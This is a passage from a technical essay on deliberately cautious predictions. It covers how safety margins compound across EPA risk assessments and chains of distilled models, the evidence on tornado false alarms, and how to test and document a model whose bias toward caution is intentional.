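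Zhang and colleagues tested 39 models on pairs of texts, one with the information needed to answer a question and one without it. For 35 models, unsupported answers were the more common error. Olmo-3-7B was an exception, answering 12% of the questions when the text was insufficient but abstaining on 48% when it was sufficient.

Training with this reward worked well only with suitable data. The table gives the share of questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered without sufficient text and the share on which it abstained despite having sufficient text. Single-hop questions require one fact, and multi-hop questions require combining several.

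| Training data | Multi-hop: unsupported answers | Multi-hop: needless abstentions | Single-hop: unsupported answers | Single-hop: needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 7% | 45% | 6% |
| Sufficient multi-hop texts, insufficient single-hop texts | 63% | 3% | 1% | 62% |
| Both texts for every question | 18% | 11% | 14% | 8% |

When the sufficient and insufficient texts came from different sources, the model learned to answer one kind of question and abstain on the other. Training on both kinds of text for every question cut unsupported answers by more than two thirds, while needless abstentions rose by only 2 to 4 percentage points. When trained only on sufficient texts, both Llama models in that experiment answered every question whose text was insufficient. When trained only on insufficient texts, they mostly abstained. An even mix gave about the best results, so a developer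 has to balance the examples as well as the penalties.

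## What cautious estimates do to later decisions

In the methods described so far, whoever set the cost ratio usually also decided how to act on the model's output. But many estimates go through several teams before anyone acts on them. An agency that regulates chemicals may multiply one team's estimate of exposure by another team's estimate of toxicity, then compare the result with its estimates for other chemicals. If each team leans toward caution, the result includes a margin of unknown size. Regulators and their critics have argued about the consequences since the 1980s, mostly over cancer risks in the United States.

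### How cautious choices multiply

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the cancer risk from a chemical. The EPA aimed for a "plausible upper bound" and not a best estimate, and its senior officials usually saw only that number. Its analysts had room for a cautious choice at every stage:

| Stage | Example | Effect on the estimate |
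|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Early figures for benzene from one kind of chemical plant | About 5 times the EPA's own final figure |
| Exposure | Weather data from Pittsburgh, where pollution often stays near the ground | Over 50% too high on average, according to the industry |
| Risk at low doses | The upper 95% confidence limit instead of the best-fitting value | Usually 2–3 times higher |
| From mice to people | Doses scaled by body surface instead of weight | About 13 times higher |

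The analysts also counted both benign and malignant tumours and relied on the most sensitive strain of animal. To estimate the "maximum individual risk", they assumed that someone spends their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

Each cautious estimate may be reasonable by itself, but the margins multiply when the estimates are combined. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and analysts use twice the expected value of each, their estimate is $2^5=32$ times the expected risk. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, a group of decision analysts tried two values for each of three factors, and the highest resulting risk was 35,000 times the lowest. Analysts following standard practice would have used the highest, although nobody knew which combination was right.

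### Why unequal margins change the order of risks

If every estimate were 32 times too high, an agency could still tell which risks were largest. It can't if the margins differ:

| Chemical | True harm | Margin | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | ×2 | 20 |
| B | 5 | ×8 | 40 |

An agency that can eliminate only one of these risks will eliminate B, leaving a harm of 10 when it could have left 5. The result is worse if A and B are competing pesticides. Farmers who used B switch to A after the ban, and the harm from their spraying doubles. The estimates reverse the true order of the harms whenever the ratio between the margins (here 4) is larger than the ratio between the true harms (here 2).

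Applying the same cautious rule to every chemical can overstate some risks more than others. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if analysts always use the result from the most sensitive species, the bias grows with the number of species tested. A chemical can therefore look more dangerous simply because researchers have studied it more. Suppose each test is typically off by a factor of 3 in either direction. The higher of two results is then typically 1.9 times too high, and the highest of four is 3.1 times too high.

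Their main real case is the EPA's 1985 decision to cut the amount of lead in petrol. Critics objected that this might increase benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating from workers who breathed more than 1,000 times the concentration in ordinary air. For lead, it counted only effects documented near current exposures, and its estimate of deaths covered only white men aged 40 to 59. The comparison was therefore heavily biased toward overstating benzene's risk relative to lead's, but this didn't change the decision. The EPA estimated that cutting lead might prevent 5,000 deaths a year, while benzene from service stations caused fewer than four cancers a year.

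The case shows how unequal the margins can be, but it doesn't show that they led to a worse decision. Nichols and Zeckhauser also cite a review that found cancer regulations cost much more per life saved than safety regulations. That pattern fits their argument, although public fear of cancer could also explain it. Nichols and Zeckhauser leave open whether cautious assessment raised or lowered total risk.

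### Were the estimates too high?

In 1989, Adam Finkel, a risk analyst at the research institute Resources for the Future, replied to critics of cautious assessment. Finkel accepted that cautious assessment can distort priorities, but doubted that its estimates were generally too high. For about two dozen substances with good data on both animals and people, one group found that cautious estimates extrapolated from animals agreed fairly well, on average, with the potency observed in people. Other studies found that models of how pollution spreads often underestimated the amount.

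Finkel also listed omissions that make estimates too low. Assessments commonly ignored the chemicals that people inhale from hot shower water, and they assumed that people were all equally susceptible, like inbred laboratory rats. The EPA had cut its potency estimate for the solvent methylene chloride by a factor of 9. A later analysis of the uncertainty suggested that an estimate with only a 5% chance of being too low would have been 1.5 times higher than the original.

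This evidence weakens the claim that the estimates were wildly exaggerated, but it covers only parts of the calculation. Most of the substances with good human data, such as cigarette smoke and vinyl chloride, are harmful enough for epidemiologists to detect the effect, so agreement on them is a poor guide to weak or doubtful carcinogens. Nichols and Zeckhauser list choices that push estimates upward but don't measure the error in the final estimate. Shamoun and Calabrese (2015), in *On Objective Risk*, observe that claims about over- or underestimation have been untestable because they imply knowledge of the true risk.

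### When a cautious estimate is close to the mean

Finkel's mathematical objection is that when uncertainty is skewed, a value that is unlikely to be too low can be close to the mean. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average radon level was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about one home in five exceeded that level because a few very high readings raised the average.

Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, uses this point to answer the charge that cautious steps multiply. If each step's cautious value is at or below its mean, multiplying several of them doesn't overstate the expected risk. Whether that condition holds depends on how uncertain each step is. Suppose the logarithm of each factor is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The 95th percentile divided by the mean is then

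$$e^{1.645\sigma-\sigma^2/2}.$$

The table gives this ratio for one factor and for the product of five independent factors. The first column gives one standard deviation as a multiple of the median.

| Uncertainty in each factor | 95th percentile ÷ mean | Five such choices multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| ×2 or ÷2 | 2.5 | 90 |
| ×10 or ÷10 | 3.1 | 290 |
| ×25 or ÷25 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| ×50 or ÷50 | 0.3 | 0.002 |

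Finkel's answer works only when each factor is uncertain by a factor of about 27 or more in either direction. The risk at low doses may be that uncertain, since competing models often differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. The emissions and exposure figures in the first table are less uncertain than that, so for steps like those the margins multiply much as Nichols and Zeckhauser describe.

The same skew is a good reason to distrust a "best estimate". When a quantity is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, its mean is 14 times its median, so an analyst who reports the median understates the expected harm by that ratio. Nichols and Zeckhauser avoid this error by recommending the mean. If a risk is 1 in 100,000 with 90% probability and 1 in 10,000 with 10% probability, they would use 1.9 in 100,000, almost twice the most likely value.

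### Who should choose the margin

Finkel's 1994 paper is an appendix to a US National Research Council committee's report on the EPA's methods. The committee could not agree on how cautious the EPA's standard assumptions should be, so it also published an opposing appendix, the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. Both use the example of a trip to the airport. Finkel argues that a sensible traveller wants a cautious estimate of the journey time, because arriving ten minutes late is much worse than arriving ten minutes early. *Making Full Use* replies that most travellers would prefer to know that the trip normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20% chance of a 10 to 30 minute delay and less than a 5% chance of taking over an hour. A traveller with a flight to catch can then leave earlier than one who is meeting a friend.

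The opposing appendix also warns that if officials receive only one cautious number, whoever picks the assumptions behind it decides the policy. Such a number can also change a great deal. The upper bound on the cancer risk from formaldehyde at 1 part per million fell from 1.6% to 0.28% and then to 0.033% as researchers learned how much of it reaches the tissues at risk.

Finkel objects that if the analyst reports only a central estimate, any margin added afterwards will be haphazard. Suppose an official multiplies every median by 10. The result will be too low about once in 2,000 cases if the uncertainty is a factor of 2, but in one case in six if it is a factor of 10. This is the fixed-margin problem from the section on losses, and the remedy is again to report the spread along with the central estimate.

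Philosophers disagree about whether advisers can leave such judgements to others. *On the Mitigation of Inductive Risk* describes Heather Douglas's view that scientists who advise governments have a moral duty to consider the possible consequences of their scientific choices. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends value-neutral risk assessment against such arguments. Even if Douglas is right, an adviser can meet that duty by investigating the worst cases thoroughly and reporting how likely they are, without raising the central estimate.

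### Chains of models

The arithmetic also applies when developers train models on each other's outputs. The following figures are illustrations and not measurements of real models.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that a car needs 40 metres to stop. Developers distil it through five successive students, adding 20% to the predictions each time. The margins compound to $1.2^5\approx 2.5$, so the last student predicts about 100 metres. If the carmaker doesn't know about these margins and adds 20% of its own, the car starts braking about 119 metres from the obstacle.

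Cost weights on a classifier's loss also compound. If five developers in turn each weight harmful cases twice as heavily as harmless ones, the estimated odds of harm grow 32-fold, and a true probability of 1% becomes an estimate of 24%. Each round of weighted training damages calibration in the same way.

An asymmetric loss on numerical predictions adds a margin only where the student can't copy its teacher exactly. Suppose each of five successive models loses some information, which adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. With a pinball loss weighted four to one, the best margin for each step on its own is 8.4, so five developers who each use it add 42 in total. But independent errors partly cancel, so the combined standard deviation is only 22 and the best margin for the whole chain is 19, less than half of what the developers added.

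Estimates from models with different histories are also hard to compare. If two risks have true sizes of 10 and 7, and their estimates come from models that went through two and five rounds that each added a 20% margin, the reported sizes are 14.4 and 17.4, which reverses their order.

Users may try to correct for caution they suspect but can't measure. Nichols and Zeckhauser warn that officials who know risk estimates are inflated may start to discount them, which makes policy even less consistent. A driver-assistance team that receives a prediction of 48 metres and wrongly assumes it includes a 100% margin will halve it to 24, although the car needs 40.

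### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

People may also discount warnings. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings with no tornado). Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. The usual explanation is that residents stop taking shelter after many false alarms.

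Later surveys complicate that explanation. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of severe weather in their area. People were less likely to have taken protective action in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. The published estimate is that a share 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting. But the actual share did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, and these perceptions had no significant effect on whether people acted. If false alarms discourage action by eroding trust, we would expect perceptions to matter. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the link between false alarms and inaction, which could reflect some other difference between counties.

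Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect among 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents thought 39% of warnings were false alarms, while the measured ratio in their counties averaged about 87%. The measured ratio did not predict whether they reported taking action. The published figures for the first two of the four surveys imply that a ratio 10 percentage points higher changed the odds of acting by between −3% and +15%. That range excludes the 18% fall in the earlier survey. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act.

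Measurement problems may explain part of the conflict. Each county averaged only about 13 warnings over five years, so its ratio was noisy, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The surveys also rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour. Simmons and Sutter count actual deaths and injuries, but they can't observe whether anyone ignored a warning. The evidence supports treating lost trust as a real possibility but doesn't provide a reliable estimate of its size.

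Reducing false alarms also has drawbacks. Lim and colleagues report that since 2012 a smaller share of US tornado warnings have been false alarms, but forecasters have also detected fewer tornadoes in advance and given less notice. They also cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and colleagues, which found that missed tornadoes and false alarms both lowered trust in the weather service.

The number of people a warning system protects depends on how often it detects danger and how often people respond. Suppose a more cautious threshold raises the share of tornadoes with a warning from 60% to 80%. That threshold protects more people unless the share who respond falls by more than a quarter, for example from 70% to below 52.5%. The decision thresholds in earlier sections don't account for such a drop because they assume that people respond to every alarm in the same way. People who review a guard model's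 alerts or encounter its needless refusals might also start to ignore or avoid it, but we can't infer how quickly from tornado studies.

### One estimate for several users

An estimate that several people will use should be accurate, with its uncertainty and any recommended margin stated separately. The two sides of the cancer dispute came close to agreeing on this. Nichols and Zeckhauser want analysts to report a range of estimates with their probabilities, and want officials to base most decisions on the mean. In a 1989 article, Finkel recommends replacing single estimates with a description of the uncertainty, so that officials can choose openly how cautious to be.

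In the earlier example with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, a user with pinball costs of four to one can then plan for 108.4, a user with costs of nine to one can plan for 112.8, and someone comparing average outcomes can use 100. If the model reports only 112.8, nobody can recover the other two numbers, because a mean of 106.4 and a standard deviation of 5 would give the same forecast at nine to one.

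A cautious number is still reasonable for a single known purpose. Finkel's 1994 paper gives the example of screening, where a deliberately high estimate is used to identify chemicals that need a fuller study, which then corrects the exaggeration. *Default and Inference Options* argues that organizations also need biased default assumptions to control the decisions they delegate, because junior staff may otherwise make choices that senior officials would reject. In both cases, the developer should record the size of the margin with the estimate, so that anyone who later compares the estimate with others, or distils the model, can remove the margin first.

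## Checking a deliberately biased model

A model with a cautious bias should fail some standard accuracy tests, because they treat any systematic bias as a fault. The developer needs other tests to check whether the bias has the intended direction and size and lowers the cost of errors.

### Why standard tests mislead

Economists have tested forecasts since 1969 with the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, which fits a straight line to past forecasts and outcomes:

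$$\text{outcome}=\alpha+\beta\times\text{forecast}+\text{error}.$$

The forecasts pass if $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1. The test is still in use, for example in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025).

Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, show that this standard is right for squared error, but that under other losses the best forecast can be biased and its errors can be correlated over time.

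In the earlier example with pinball costs of four to one and a standard deviation of 10, the best forecast is 8.4 above the mean. If the mean varies from day to day, the regression gives $\beta=1$ but $\alpha=-8.4$, so the best forecast fails the test.

If the mean stays at 100 but the standard deviation switches between 10 and 20, the best forecasts are 108.4 and 116.8. The average outcome is 100 after both forecasts, so $\beta$ is 0, and an analyst would normally conclude that the forecasts were worthless. If the more variable days come in runs, a large overshoot today also makes one tomorrow more likely, which looks like a failure to learn from past errors.

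Patton and Timmermann's alternative is to test the slope of the loss at each forecast, which they call the generalized forecast error. For the best forecast, this slope averages zero and is uncorrelated with anything the forecaster knew at the time. For the three losses used earlier, the average is zero when:

| Loss | Condition on new data |
|---|---|
| Pinball, 4 to 1 | 80% of outcomes fall below the prediction |
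| Asymmetric squared, 4 to 1 | Total over-prediction is four times total under-prediction |
| LINEX | The average of $e^{a(Y-x)}$ is 1 |

### Direction

Before training, the developer should confirm that the code penalizes the more harmful error more heavily. Computing the loss for a perfect prediction and for errors of equal size in each direction is enough. The perfect prediction should have the lowest loss, and the more harmful error should have the highest.

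The direction of the asymmetry is worth checking because published papers get it wrong. NASA's score for engine-life predictions divides late errors by 10 and early ones by 13, which penalizes late errors more. *Explicit Context Integrated Recurrent Neural Network for Sensor Data Applications* (Dutta Baruah and Muñoz Organero, 2023) swaps the two constants, although its text describes late errors as more heavily penalized. *Temporal Convolutional Memory Networks for Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Industrial Machinery* (2018) has the right constants but a stray minus sign, which makes the penalty shrink as a prediction gets later. It also omits the "−1" that sets the score of a perfect prediction to zero.

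| Formula | Perfect prediction | 20 cycles early | 20 cycles late |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's score | 0 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Constants swapped | 0 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Stray minus sign, no "−1" | 1 | 4.7 | 0.1 |

*An empirical evaluation of attention-based multi-head models* (2021) has the same stray minus sign. It also defines the error as true life minus predicted life, which makes late predictions negative, but then describes them as positive. *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) gives the correct formula but calls underestimates "late" in its explanation.

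These may be only printing errors, since the code behind the results could be correct. But anyone who copies the formula with swapped constants into a training loss will get a model that tends to predict late. Dutta Baruah and Muñoz Organero report an 87% better score than earlier models on one set of engines. If their code matches the printed formula, that comparison isn't valid. Their 39% improvement in root-mean-square error doesn't depend on the constants.

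A reversed loss is easy to recognize in a trained model. With the two pinball weights swapped, a model meant to predict the 0.8 quantile predicts the 0.2 quantile instead. In the example with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, it predicts 91.6 instead of 108.4. Its expected cost is 39.2, compared with 14.0 for the correct forecast and 19.9 for the mean, so swapping the weights is much worse than weighting both errors equally.

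### Coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall below the prediction. For a 0.8 quantile, it should be 80%. With 1,000 independent cases, a correct model's measured coverage will be within about 2.5 percentage points of that 95% of the time. A result of 74% therefore indicates that the margin is too small, and 86% that it is too large. A result near 20% suggests that the loss has the penalties for predicting too high and too low swapped.

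The cases must be new to the model, because a quantile model can reach the target coverage on its training data even if it predicts new cases badly. They should also be independent. A thousand frames from ten drives contain much less information than a thousand frames from a thousand drives, so their margin of error is wider than 2.5 points.

Extreme quantiles are harder to check. For a 0.99 quantile, about 10 outcomes in 1,000 should exceed the prediction, and any count from 4 to 16 is consistent with that rate. From 1,000 outcomes, the developer could not distinguish a true exceedance rate of 1% from one of 1.5%.

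A small miss in coverage often raises expected cost only slightly. In the mean-100 example, a forecast with 74% coverage has an expected cost only 2% above the minimum. A small miss is still worth investigating, because it may be the average of a much larger miss in some cases and none in others.

### Coverage within groups

Suppose half the cases have a standard deviation of 10 and the other half 20, with the same mean. A single margin of 11.7 gives 80% coverage overall but not within either group:

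| | Standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with a common margin of 11.7 | 88% | 72% |
| Average shortfall with the common margin | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Margin needed for 80% coverage | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| Average shortfall with that margin | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The averages count cases without a shortfall as zero. The common margin increases the average shortfall in the more variable group by more than half, but it raises the total expected cost by only 4%, so a test of overall cost could easily miss the problem. If the groups are two hospitals or two neighbourhoods, the more variable one bears most of the remaining harm. Christoffersen and Diebold showed that the best margin depends on the spread, so a model that ignores the spread will have this fault.

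*Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle, 2023) adapts the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression to quantiles. The main test checks whether a forecast is the best one given only the information in the forecast itself. When the 0.8-quantile forecast is 110, for example, about 80% of outcomes should fall below 110. A model with the common margin would pass this test, because it gives both groups the same forecast and that forecast has 80% coverage overall. To detect the fault, the developer has to test against information beyond the forecast, such as each case's group, and Fosten and colleagues extend their method to allow this.

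The groups must depend only on what was known when the model made its prediction. Grouping by the outcome makes even a perfect model appear to fail. For example, a constant forecast of 108.4 is below the outcome in all of the 20% of cases with the highest outcomes.

Coverage is also harder to judge in small groups. In a group of 500, chance can move coverage by about 3.5 points, so 72% is clear evidence of a fault, but in a group of 50 it can move coverage by 11 points, so 72% could easily be due to chance. If the developer checks 20 groups, one will probably fall outside its 95% range by chance.

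### Realised cost

A model can have the right coverage and still be a poor predictor. For example, a forecaster who ignores current information and always gives the long-run 0.8 quantile achieves 80% coverage. The developer therefore has to measure the cost of the model's errors on held-out cases, using the cost ratio the model was trained for.

Guler, Ng and Xiao (2014), in *Mincer-Zarnovitz Quantile and Expectile Regressions for Forecast Evaluations under Aysmmetric Loss Functions*, show that the choice of measure can change which forecast looks better. They made 400 forecasts of each simulated series, using the latest 100 values each time. For a series in which each value depended on the previous one plus normally distributed noise, they compared a 0.8-quantile forecast with one from ARIMA, a standard time-series model that predicts the mean. The quantile forecast had a higher root-mean-square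 error, at 4.24 against 3.21. But when forecasting too low was penalized four times as heavily as forecasting too high, its loss was 28% lower, at 1.80 against 2.50.

But this comparison doesn't show that training on the asymmetric loss was worthwhile, because the ARIMA forecast had no margin. If its errors were normally distributed, adding 2.7 to every forecast would also have reduced its cost to about 1.80. The specially trained model should be compared with an unbiased model whose forecasts are adjusted for the costs afterwards, using a margin matched to the spread of each case. As with classifiers, the developer should keep that simpler design unless the specially trained model clearly beats it.

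The comparison model also has to start out unbiased. In *Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, Della Libera, Andreoli and colleagues (2024) trained engine-life models that output uncertainty estimates, then subtracted a margin from each prediction. The margin was the model's standard deviation multiplied by the share of its training-data predictions that were late. The NASA score improved in all 16 combinations of model and engine set. For one model, it fell from 2,259 to 2,034 while the root-mean-square error rose slightly, from 18.27 to 18.60 cycles, which is the usual tradeoff for a cautious bias.

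In 13 of the 16 combinations, however, the root-mean-square error also fell. That can happen only if the original predictions tended to be late, at least where the model was most uncertain. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from removing an accidental bias toward late predictions, the more dangerous error. Correcting each model's average error first would have separated that effect from the benefit of caution.

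### Sensitivity to the cost ratio

Since the cost ratio is usually uncertain, the developer should recalculate the costs over a plausible range of ratios. The table shows these costs for Guler and colleagues' forecasts. The two weights are scaled to a fixed total, so costs can be compared only within a row.

| True cost ratio | Forecast made for 4 to 1 | Forecast made for the true ratio | ARIMA, no margin |
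|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 3.45 | 2.58 | 2.55 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 2.90 | 2.48 | 2.53 |
| 2.3 to 1 | 2.35 | 2.23 | 2.51 |
| 4 to 1 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 2.50 |
| 9 to 1 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.48 |

The forecast made for a 4 to 1 ratio beats the unadjusted one whenever the true ratio is above about 2 to 1. If the plausible range is 3 to 10, the developer can justify the cautious bias without knowing the exact ratio. If the range extends down to 1, the bias could increase the loss from errors by a third, so the developer should narrow the range before using it.

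When many ratios are tested one at a time, some differences will look significant by chance, and the usual corrections work badly. In Barendse and Patton's simulations (*Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, 2022), one standard test with an intended false positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of up to 50%, and another was so strict that it often missed real differences. Their own test takes the largest difference in cost over the whole range, relative to its uncertainty, and resamples the data to find how large a difference chance alone would produce.

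### Changes after deployment

A model that passes every check can become too cautious, or not cautious enough, when it is used on different cases. Suppose a hospital calibrates a pneumonia classifier on patients of whom 1% have the disease, and flags every X-ray with a probability above 1%. It then uses the classifier with the same threshold at a clinic where only 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. If sick patients' X-rays look the same in both places, and so do healthy patients', a stated probability of 1% at the clinic corresponds to a true risk of about 0.1%. The threshold now treats a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than the 99 times the hospital chose. To restore that ratio, the clinic should raise the threshold to about 9%.

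The organizers of a 2008 competition on engine-life prediction tested for a similar weakness by changing the distribution of remaining lives in the final test, according to *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* (Ramasso and Saxena, 2014). They did this partly to catch methods that capped their predictions to avoid heavy penalties for predicting failure too late. Such a cap works well if few engines have long to run, but causes large early errors if many do.

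The best total score (lower is better) was 512 on the 218 engines of the preliminary test, or 2.3 per engine, and 5,636 on the 435 engines of the final test, or 13.0 per engine. Between those two entries, the root-mean-square error less than doubled, from 12.4 to 23.4 cycles, while the asymmetric score per engine rose more than fivefold. The entries may have come from different teams, so the figures don't measure how much any one method deteriorated.

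Developers should therefore keep checking coverage after deployment, but acting on the model's predictions can prevent them from observing the outcomes they need. If an airline overhauls an engine because its predicted life is short, nobody learns when that engine would have failed. The remaining engines are mostly those with long predictions, so coverage measured on them may not represent the whole fleet. Leaving a few engines in service longer to find out would be dangerous, but inspecting the removed parts for wear can provide some of the missing evidence.

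### What to record

Later users can repeat these checks only if they know what the model was meant to do. For a forecast of 108.4, the developer's record might read: "0.8 quantile; pinball loss, with shortfalls weighted 4 to 1 relative to overshoots; unadjusted mean 100, standard deviation 10; ratio chosen by the head of operations for stock planning." The developer should also record the sign convention for errors and the population used for the checks.

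Keeping the unadjusted prediction and its spread lets other users apply their own ratios and also allows the margin to be updated when conditions change. Della Libera and colleagues note that their correction can be recalculated from new data, which requires the original predictions.

An auditor who doesn't know the target ratio has to infer it from past errors, with the difficulties described earlier, or use a weaker test. Patton and Timmermann show that if the spread and shape of the uncertainty stay constant, the errors of the best one-step forecast may be biased but should not be correlated over time, whatever the loss function. Testing for this correlation can show that a forecaster ignored useful information, but not whether a margin of 8.4 is the right size, because any constant margin would pass.

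The record should name whoever chose the ratio because the choice is a judgement about harm, and the harm may change. If a new supplier can deliver within a day, for example, running out of stock does less harm, and the head of operations can lower the ratio. Without this record, a developer who finds a bias of 8.4 might remove it as a fault, or keep it after the reason for it has gone.
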